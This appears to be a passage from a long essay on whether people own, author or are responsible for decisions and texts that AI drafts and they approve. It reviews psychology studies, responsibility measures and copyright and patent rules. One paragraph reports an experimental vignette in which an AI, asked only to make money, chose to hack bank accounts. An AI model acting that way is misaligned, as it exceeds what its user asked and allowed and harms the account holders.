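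Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the tool and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The average ratings were 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but only 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. One participant, who had picked from the AI's options at every step, no longer knew "if this was what I wanted in the first place". Another thought they would have felt more ownership if the original idea had been their own. The ratings suggest that someone can feel in control of a process without feeling that they made the result, though a study of eight people with no control group can't establish that the tool works.

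### Signing the postcard

Before chatbots became popular, researchers noticed a gap between feeling that a text is one's own and claiming to be its author. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2022 study in which 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a card by GPT-3, chose one of three AI-written cards, and were given one finished AI-written card. They then posted each card online and filled in the author's name.

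Participants felt that the card they wrote themselves belonged to them much more than the AI cards did. Their sense of ownership did not differ significantly among the three kinds of AI card, so the study found no evidence that choosing from three drafts, as Mara does in Version B, felt more like ownership than being handed one, though with 30 people it could have missed a modest difference. Yet for each kind of AI card, 23 or 24 of the 30 participants left the AI out of the author field. The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect. In a second study with 96 people, participants were more willing to say that a text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human than when they thought it was an AI.

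A signature is poor evidence that the signer feels the work is theirs. In Goffman's terms, people signed as principals for words they didn't feel they had authored, as politicians often do with speeches. One participant said this should be fine as long as the person "reviews the text before it is sent". Others worried that a friend would be offended by a card the sender hadn't bothered to write. In the 2026 survey too, people's willingness to mention AI depended more on what their colleagues would think than on whether they felt the work was theirs.

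Later studies have looked for ways to restore the feeling of ownership. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people feel more ownership of a story when they write a longer prompt for it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI assistance lowered ratings of ownership by 0.85 and 1.03 points, and personalization raised them by 0.43. Personalization had made no detectable difference to how much people felt the postcards were theirs.

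Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "own". In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers who had worked with AI and found that the writers used the word in three ways: the style was theirs, the ideas were theirs, or they had put in the effort. Bradford Smith could claim the ideas in his posts about the implant, but not all the phrasing. When he chose the bouquet of carrots, he could claim neither the idea nor much effort, though he may well have felt that the joke was in his style.

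### Feeling that one did it

Questionnaires record what people say about their work after thinking about it. Psychologists also try to measure a more immediate sense of having caused something, using people's perception of time. When someone deliberately presses a key and a tone follows, the gap between them seems shorter than it is, but when the movement is involuntary, the gap seems longer. Psychologists call the shortening *intentional binding* and treat it as a sign that the person feels they produced the result. The man who closed his hand through an implant showed a similar effect.

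Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used this effect to study what happens when a computer carries out an instruction. In their first experiment, a key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction and a square moved that way. The 35 participants whose data they analysed underestimated the time between the press and the beep, but overestimated the time between the voice and the movement.

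The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, was a game in which a character moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds people chose the direction with an arrow key. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After the key press, the computer said "left" or "right", and the character then moved that way. The gap between the press and the voice seemed shorter than it was, but the gap between the voice and the movement did not, whichever key they had pressed.

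The researchers asked participants directly how much they had caused the character to move. Participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly denied it when they had pressed the space bar, even though the character would not have moved without that press.

Someone who approves a draft without reading it is like someone pressing the space bar, because they start something without determining what it is. If Mara has read the draft, she knows what she is approving, but with only one draft she can't choose an alternative. Didion and colleagues conclude that an immediate feeling of agency may never arise, so designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions should encourage them to reflect.

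The timing results are harder to interpret. The last gap begins with the computer's voice rather than the person's action, so it may have been a poor place to look for a feeling of control. The measure also assumes that a shortened gap reflects this feeling, which participants never report. Even if the assumption is right, we can't tell who made a decision from the absence of the feeling. A contract that takes effect a month after a woman signs it is still hers, even though she will hardly experience the two events as closer together than they were.

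### How onlookers judge a reviewer

Other people can't see Mara's feelings, so they have to judge from what she did. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 a story about a legal decision that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each person read one of three versions, then rated the human reviewer and the AI on scales from 1 to 7. Liu and Li measured ownership by asking whether the decision seemed to belong to the reviewer and reflect the reviewer's own judgement.

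| AI involvement | What happened | Reviewer's ownership | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The AI found and organized documents; the reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation. | 5.66 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Moderate | The AI wrote a recommendation with reasons; the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject it. | 4.70 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
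| High | The AI did most of the analysis; the reviewer looked mainly for obvious procedural errors and confirmed the result. | 3.88 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

In the moderate version, the reviewer had every right an approver could want, including the right to amend the proposal. Readers still rated the decision nearly a full point lower on how much it was the reviewer's own than when the AI only found documents. In the high version, which is closest to rubber-stamping, the average rating was just below the midpoint of the scale.

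The three versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had, and how many chances there were to intervene, so we can't tell whether readers cared that the AI drafted the recommendation or that the reviewer had less power over it. Separating these features would take at least eight versions. The ownership ratings may also partly measure reading comprehension. Someone who has just read that the AI did most of the analysis will naturally disagree that the decision reflects the reviewer's own judgement.

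In the triage experiments, onlookers held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorize decisions or could only intervene. The system did the sorting in both cases, whereas Liu and Li also changed who did the thinking, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Perhaps onlookers care more about who worked out the answer than about whether the person had to authorize it.

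*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people also infer less about a sender's moral character from messages labelled as AI-assisted. They rarely took the use of AI as a sign of coldness or bad character, and usually put it down to laziness or difficulty finding the words. If Mara's brother knew that an AI wrote "I'd rather you had the house", he might not think worse of her, but he would have less reason to believe that she is generous. This is close to a judgement about attributability, since he would doubt how far the message expresses her values.

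### Less credit, the same blame

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that people who use AI can more easily deserve blame for bad results than credit for good ones. Credit usually requires effort, talent or sacrifice, whereas carelessness is enough for blame. Someone who publishes an AI's article without much work has therefore done too little to earn praise if it helps people, but enough to earn blame if it misleads them. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes such users as "losing on both sides".

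Some of the same researchers tested the idea in 2023 with 1,802 people in four countries. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, described a blogger named Robin who produces a post, skims it quickly and publishes it. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin writes it by hand, uses a standard language model, or uses one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for writing by hand:

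| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalized model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

A programming error spoiled the comparison with writing by hand in Singapore. The loss of credit with a standard model was statistically significant in all three countries. Blame did not fall significantly in any of them, and it rose in Britain. With the personalized model, Robin got about as much credit as for writing by hand. Several participants explained that this model drew on Robin's earlier work, so they seem to have counted the effort Robin had put into that work.

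The experiment supports both halves of the asymmetry, but the second half was easy to confirm because Robin skims the post in every version, and so is equally careless with or without AI. A user who checked the post thoroughly and still missed a subtle error might get less blame than Robin did.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that blame stays with people. In four studies, participants considered a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. They weren't told which member had caused it. Participants assigned a person 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they had to imagine being that person. The researchers traced this to a belief that an AI has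 less freedom to act differently. They hadn't registered their predictions in advance, and every study was about bank loans. The studies also compared an AI partner with a human one, not with working alone, so the results support the asymmetry only indirectly.

Other evidence suggests that users don't always keep the blame. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants judged a case in which an AI hacked into bank accounts. When the user had told it to make money by hacking, participants gave the user 86.7 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47.4. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the user's blame fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. The reviewer in the legal story was likewise judged less responsible as the AI did more.

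An approval step could change that. Suppose the AI had shown the user its plan to hack the accounts, and the user had clicked "approve". Carro and Lagnado didn't test this version, but participants would probably have been less lenient, because the user would have known about the hacking and could have stopped it. If the plan were too technical for the user to follow, however, approving it might make them a moral crumple zone.

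How much people blame a user also depends on whom else they can blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many mock jurors blamed an AI system when they could assign it a share of the fault. When they couldn't, they often blamed the user or the victim instead. A real court can't make software pay damages, so jurors may blame a user when they would rather blame the AI. Such blame is weak evidence of whose decision they thought it was.

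The case for the first half of the asymmetry is stronger, at least for standard models. The second half seems to hold when the user was careless or knew what the AI would do, but not when the AI did something harmful that the user hadn't asked for or seen.

### When the feeling is wrong

People's sense of ownership depends partly on memory, which AI makes less reliable. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each one, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, the researchers asked them where each idea and sentence had come from.

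Participants did worst when they and the chatbot had shared the work. Their odds of correctly naming the source of an idea were 95 per cent lower when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence than when they had done both themselves. For example, someone who correctly identified 95 per cent of their unaided ideas (odds of 19 to 1) would be right slightly less than half the time after such a drop. The odds were 86 per cent lower when the idea was the participant's and the chatbot had written the sentence. So people can mistake an AI's idea for their own, and they can also credit an AI with an idea of theirs. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered.

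The feeling can be wrong even in the moment. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and others in which participants kept their arms at their sides under a smock while someone behind them reached through the sleeves. Participants reported feeling some control over the other person's arms, especially when they heard each movement described before it happened. A model that predicts Mara well might produce the same illusion. If she has begun to think "See you at six" when those words appear on her menu, she may feel that she wrote them.

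She can also wrongly feel that a decision wasn't hers. Suppose she spends a week thinking about the house, decides to sell, and then finds that the AI has already drafted the reply she had in mind. Clicking to approve it may not feel like deciding, and she may say afterwards that the AI handled it. But she had made the decision before she saw the draft, which only saved her the typing.

Onlookers' judgements are a different kind of evidence. "One's own decision" is an ordinary expression, so how people use it is some guide to what it means. If they regularly distinguish between approving a recommendation and working one out, anyone whose theory treats the two alike has to explain why. They might argue that people confuse ownership with effort, or with deserving praise. Robin's readers gave less credit for the standard model's post, but one of them still wrote that "if you publish it under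 your name, it's your responsibility". That reader was holding Robin accountable, which people can do without believing that the post expressed what Robin thinks.

A majority can also be mistaken about a particular case. A more telling experiment would keep the proposal, the click and the result the same, and change only what the approver does beforehand. In one version Mara would read the draft, weigh it against what she wants and click, and in the other she would click without reading. On the endorsement theories, readers should call the sale her own decision only in the first version. If they called it the AI's decision in both, the defenders of origination would have better evidence than any of these studies provides.

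## How large must the human contribution be?

In Liu and Li's study, readers rated a reviewer's ownership of a legal decision from 1 to 7. Using such a scale assumes that ownership comes in degrees, and people do say that a plan was partly theirs. But a judge can't tell a defendant that the sentence she gave him is only partly hers.

On the *degree view*, a decision can be more or less a person's own, and no particular amount of contribution is a cutoff. On the *threshold view*, a decision isn't hers at all until she has contributed some minimum.

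Each view has an awkward consequence. If ownership is only a matter of degree, someone who clicks without reading may still own the decision a little, and Mara's brother can learn only how far the decision to sell was hers, not whether she made it. If there is a threshold, two almost identical approvals can get opposite verdicts. Perhaps Mara has decided if she thinks about the sale for ten minutes and hasn't if she clicks after one second, but it would be odd if a single second in between made the difference. A defender of thresholds can answer that the line is blurred, like the line between short and tall people, and that plenty of people are still clearly tall.

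The two views are compatible. Exam marks come in degrees, and a pass mark turns them into a yes or no. Examiners can set a higher pass mark when more depends on the result, as they might for pilots. Similarly, a glance at a draft might be enough to make a dinner invitation Mara's own but not the sale of her house.

It isn't obvious why the stakes should affect whose decision it is. They clearly affect how careful Mara ought to be, but carelessness is a matter of accountability, and people do make important decisions carelessly. A better explanation is that more of what she cares about bears on an important decision. Suppose that two of her concerns bear on dinner with her brother and eight bear on selling him the house, and that a decision is hers if it reflects at least three quarters of them. The same fraction then requires two concerns for the dinner and six for the house. On this explanation,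 how much thought a decision needs depends on what the person cares about, so a billionaire with nine houses might sell half of one with as little thought as Mara gives to dinner, and the decision would still be the billionaire's own.

### Three ways to measure a click

Nobody can count a person's concerns that neatly. Several researchers have tried to measure contributions in other ways, and Version A is a simple test of their methods. In it, an AI drafts an acceptance, which is sent only after Mara approves it.

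In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2018) define responsibility in terms of causation. A person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

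Mara's reply resembles the close election. The letter needed both the AI's draft and her approval to go out, so she and the AI each have a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they believe. Suppose Mara approves a draft without reading it, believing that one draft in fifty reveals something private. If this draft does, her degree of responsibility for the leak is 1, but her degree of blame is only 1/50. That seems too lenient if she ought to have known that the software reveals private information more often than she believed.

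The *Shapley value*, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a result among the parties that produced it. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Neither Mara nor the AI achieves anything alone, so whichever joins second adds the whole result. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets one half.

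If Mara would have sent the same acceptance without the AI, she gets the whole share and the AI gets none, which seems reasonable. But the shares also depend on whom we count. If a second program has to check the draft before Mara sees it, there are three necessary parties, and her share falls from a half to a third even though she does the same thing.

The third approach measures information. One *bit* is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If Mara approves a proportion *p* of drafts, her answers carry on average at most

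−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits each.

A person's yes-or-no answer to a proposal carries 1 bit of information on average if she is equally likely to approve or refuse. If she approves 98 per cent of proposals, the average falls to about 0.14 bits because her answer is easy to predict. At that rate, an approval carries about 0.03 bits and a refusal about 5.6. A free choice among eight equally likely options carries 3 bits, about as much as 21 answers at that approval rate.

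*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) applies this idea to whole texts by calculating the percentage of a text's information that comes from the human's input. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of writing a certain letter without instructions, and a 1 in 2¹⁵⁰ chance with Mara's instructions. The letter contains 200 bits of information and her instructions account for 50 of them, so her contribution is 25 per cent.

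*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to estimate the average share of an outcome that comes uniquely from the human working with an automated system. Suppose the AI is equally likely to draft an acceptance or a refusal, and Mara approves 98 per cent of each. The uncertainty about which letter, if any, will go out is about 1.12 bits, and her answer accounts for 0.14 bits, or 13 per cent. A bank employee who just follows the credit score contributes nothing by this measure. A follow-up, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), distinguishes the share a person should have in theory, the share they have in practice and the share they feel they have.

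### What the numbers leave out

The three measures give these results for a letter that Mara sends:

| What Mara does | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every draft without reading it | 1 | ½ | 0 bits |
| Considers each draft and approves 98% | 1 | ½ | 0.14 bits |
| Tosses a coin to decide whether to approve | 1 | ½ | 1 bit |
| Picks one of eight drafts, each equally likely | 1 | ½ | 3 bits |

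The first two measures can't distinguish considered approval from rubber-stamping. Measuring information can, but it ranks the coin above careful thought, because a coin is harder to predict than a person with settled values.

One repair is to count only the information that depends on the proposal. The two reviewers each rejected 2.8 per cent of proposals, one after careful reading and the other at random, so each supplied about 0.18 bits per answer. Only the careful reviewer's answers carried information about whether the proposal was bad, at about 0.09 bits per answer.

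That still doesn't cover an AI that predicts Mara perfectly. If it writes only drafts she approves, her answers carry no information, even if she thinks hard about each draft and would have rejected a bad one. The information measure depends on how often she refuses, while the rejection test depends on what she would do with a worse draft.

The amount of information in a contribution also doesn't measure its importance. A paragraph about the weather might contain a hundred bits, while the choice between accepting and declining an offer might take only one. When Mara approves an acceptance letter, most of the letter's information comes from the AI, but the sale of the house may depend on her one bit.

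Above all, none of these numbers depends on whose values the outcome serves. Suppose one company trains its AI to draft what Mara would want, another trains its AI to finish conversations quickly, and she approves 98 per cent of both sets of drafts. She gets the same scores with both, even though the second company's aim could shape ten years of her letters.

### Do causes have shares?

Mara's and the AI's Shapley values add up to 1, but their degrees of responsibility add up to 2. Which total makes sense depends partly on whether causal contribution can be divided into shares.

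Lawyers and philosophers often assume that people are more responsible for an outcome the more they did to cause it. The philosopher Sara Bernstein calls this principle Proportionality and argues that it leads to confusion. Suppose two people each poison a man's tea. In one case either dose alone would have killed him, and in the other it took both. We could say that each poisoner contributes more in the first case, because each dose was enough, or in the second, because each dose was needed. Bernstein thinks the causal relations we use in judging responsibility are indeterminate here, and that no leading theory of causation captures the differences that matter.

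Mara and the AI are like the second pair of poisoners, since each is needed and neither is enough. Her contribution therefore equals the AI's if we measure contributions by how necessary they are. But if she approves 98 per cent of what the AI writes, a draft is very nearly enough for a decision. The AI's contribution therefore grows as she becomes less likely to refuse, if we measure contributions by how close they come to being sufficient.

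Alex Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, is more optimistic and defends degrees of causal contribution, which could support partial liability in law. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, are among those who have examined whether such degrees exist at all. The five of them could count the words each person typed, but someone who typed nothing might have saved the argument by finding a mistake.

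Responsibility may not divide into shares, even if causation does. Kaiserman argues that it is a "pie fallacy" to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide among everyone involved. How responsible someone is depends on that person, the outcome and the relation between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. If Mara knowingly approves the letter that reveals her brother's secret, the fact that a carer also read and approved it doesn't halve her responsibility. Likewise, Frankfurt's two people who flick switches for the same light can both be fully responsible.

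People's judgements seem to fit this. In the experiment about an AI that hacked bank accounts, participants rated how much they blamed the AI and the user who had asked for hacking, each out of 100. The two ratings didn't have to add up to 100, and they came to 134. Compensation does have to be divided, because a court that awards the victims €10,000 can't collect €13,400, and it is easy to assume that responsibility must be divided in the same way.

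So although the AI did most of the drafting, it doesn't follow that Mara owns only the remaining share of the decision. She might own it fully, as she would if she approved a solicitor's letter after careful thought, or hardly at all, if she approved the proposal without reading it.

Vallentyne's *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) offers a different account of partial responsibility, as the extent to which an outcome reflects a person's agency. On this account, we would compare the sale with what Mara intended and understood rather than with what the AI did.

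One test of whether an outcome reflects a particular person is to imagine somebody else in their place. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) found that people hold someone more responsible when that person would have been hard to replace. Cigna could have replaced any doctor who signed denials unread with another who did the same. If Mara's neighbour Tom had been given the same draft to approve with a click, he might also have sold, but he wouldn't have done it for her brother's sake.

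### How much an author must add

Copyright offices and courts can't leave the matter at degrees, because they have to decide whether someone is an author. In the United States, only people can be authors, and copyright protects the way they express ideas, not the ideas themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains how it applies these rules to works made with AI:

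| What the person does | What copyright covers |
|---|---|
| Gets ideas from an AI, then writes the work herself | Her work, as usual |
| Writes a prompt, even a detailed one | Perhaps the prompt, but not the output |
| Revises the prompt many times | The same |
| Accepts one of the AI's outputs | Nothing |
| Gives the AI her own drawing to develop | Whatever remains visible of her drawing |
| Selects and arranges outputs creatively | The selection and arrangement, but not each output |
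| Edits an output creatively | Her changes |

The office tested a long prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The AI followed some instructions and ignored others. It also filled in the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture. It concluded that prompts convey ideas without controlling how the system expresses them, at least with the technology available in January 2025. Revising the prompt is like rolling the dice again, and the effort doesn't count because copyright depends on originality.

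Some people who wrote to the office defended *authorship by adoption*, the theory closest to ownership by approval. It goes back to a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings. The court remarked that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip and he liked the result, he could "adopt it as his and copyright it". One supporter compared a person who keeps prompting until the output looks right to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Authors Guild compared such prompting to spinning a roulette wheel. The law professor Daniel Gervais imagined a buyer who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The buyer had the idea and recognized the picture that matched it, but somebody else painted the picture.

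The U.S. Copyright Office sided with the critics. It agreed that people can be authors without controlling every detail, as when Jackson Pollock splattered paint, but Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to apply them. The engraver adopted an accident within an engraving he had otherwise made himself, whereas someone who accepts a single AI image has made no larger work that the image is part of.

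American courts have not yet settled how much a person must contribute to count as an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* because an author has to be human. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, since he had built the machine, but the court held that he had waived that argument and so did not weigh his contribution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Mills reported in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026).

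Jason Allen entered 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and sued when the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024). The government's lawyers argued in the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he had picked a favourite from images a machine had made. The case was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). In another dispute, the creator of Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick, used just seven prompts, as Brumfiel reported in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026).

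Other countries use different standards. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a man as the author of an AI image because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, which the court thought reflected his personal expression. Allen, with his 624 prompts, would probably have had a better chance there. Japanese guidelines list the number of attempts and the choice among several outputs as relevant factors. A British law of 1988 treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author, though it is unclear how this applies to modern AI.

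### Conceiving an invention

In patent law, the test for inventorship is *conception*, when a person forms a "definite and complete idea" of the invention, as Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains. In the United States, only a human can be an inventor.

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told applicants to judge AI-assisted inventions by a test that courts use for inventions made by several people. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), each inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution must be significant in quality compared with the whole invention and go beyond explaining what experts already know. A person could therefore qualify by contributing a large enough part, but not by merely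 giving the AI a problem to solve.

On 26 November 2025 the office withdrew this guidance completely. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies the same standard whether or not anyone used AI. The test for joint inventors now applies only when several humans worked together. When one person works with an AI, the question is whether that person conceived the invention. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, describe this as a significant change of policy.

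The old test compared the human's contribution with the whole, while the new one requires someone to have a complete idea in mind. Whether an approver passes the new test depends on what it means to "form" an idea. A chemist who reads and fully understands an AI's description of a molecule has a definite and complete idea of it. But she got that idea from the AI, and conception has traditionally meant producing the idea oneself.

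### Why a sale is not a picture

These tests measure origination and were never meant to identify whose decision something was. Suppose Mara tells the AI, "Accept his offer, and be nice about it." The decision is clearly hers, but the Copyright Office would treat her instruction as just a prompt, so she isn't the author of the letter the AI writes. Suppose instead that a judge receives an AI's finished ruling, agrees to it without studying the case, and rewrites every sentence in better prose. The judge may have a copyright claim to the new wording, but it would be hard to say that the judge decided the case.

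Copyright can also divide a work. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered the text and layout of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its AI-generated images. Similarly, Mara's request to keep the piano could be her own even if the rest of the letter isn't, but the sale of her half of the house can't be divided into a part she thought about and a part she didn't.

A threshold for authorship can be high because no serious harm follows if a picture has no author and anyone may copy it. But if nobody owns the decision to deny an insurance claim, the patient has nobody to ask for reasons. Setting a lower threshold for decisions to avoid this would confuse ownership with answerability, because an organization can make someone answerable for a decision they didn't make by appointing them to explain it.

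The law's rejection of adoption is a weaker objection to endorsement than it seems. Picking one picture isn't creative enough to make someone an artist, but deciding requires judgement more than creativity. When Mara accepts a proposal because of what she values, she makes a judgement about what to do.

### Amount and kind

The kind of contribution a person makes can matter more than its size. A person can set the aim, supply the decisive reason, change the content, or be ready to refuse, and only some of these are easy to measure.

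A person can set an aim in a few words. If Mara asks for a way to let her brother live in the house while she keeps her summers there, and the AI suggests selling half of her share and keeping a room, she may not need to change anything for the decision to be hers. The proposal serves her purpose even though the AI found the means. But the aim has to be specific enough to rule out some proposals. "Deal with my brother" would fit a sale, a refusal or a lawsuit.

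She can also supply the decisive reason without changing the text. Suppose the draft says she would rather her brother had the house than a stranger, but she approves it because she needs money for her care. Her brother then reads a reason other than the one she acted on.

Changes to the content are easy to see and count, but their number is a poor measure of how much they affect the decision. Someone could correct forty commas in a contract without changing the price, or halve the price by changing a single digit.

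A person's approval doesn't show whether they were ready to refuse, and other contributions don't seem to make up for a lack of that readiness. If the judge who rewrote the AI's ruling would have rewritten the opposite ruling just as willingly, another hour of polishing wouldn't make the verdict more the judge's own. This suggests that the threshold may apply to readiness to refuse, while other contributions make a decision more or less one's own once the person has met it.

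The versions of Mara's reply rank very differently depending on what we count. Suppose the drafts in Versions A, B, C and E all give a reason she hadn't thought of, and she reads and agrees with the text in all four. In Version E, she also lets the hour pass on purpose. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Version | Supplied the aim and reason | Determined the most of this reply | Judged this offer |
|---|---|---|---|
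| 0: writes it herself | 1= | 1 | 1= |
| A: approves one draft | 4= | 4= | 1= |
| B: picks from three drafts | 4= | 3 | 1= |
| C: adds the piano | 3 | 2 | 1= |
| D: sets a rule months earlier | 1= | 4= | 6 |
| E: lets a draft go out | 4= | 4= | 1= |

Defenders of origination care most about the first column, and endorsement theorists favour the third. An information measure roughly corresponds to the second. All six versions score the same on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because Mara could have prevented the acceptance in each.

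Version D's ranking changes the most. It ties for first in the first column because the AI accepts the offer based on a price that Mara chose for her own reasons. But her rule only sorts offers into two groups, so it contributes at most 1 bit for this offer, and she never judged the offer itself.

The details can also change the order. If the draft in Version A had used a reason that Mara gave the AI the week before, it would rise in the first column. If she had forgotten about the countdown in Version E, it would fall to the bottom of the third column. Version C ranks above Version A in the second column because of the piano. It would also do so if she had only added "Love to the children", though nobody would think those words made the sale of the house more her own.
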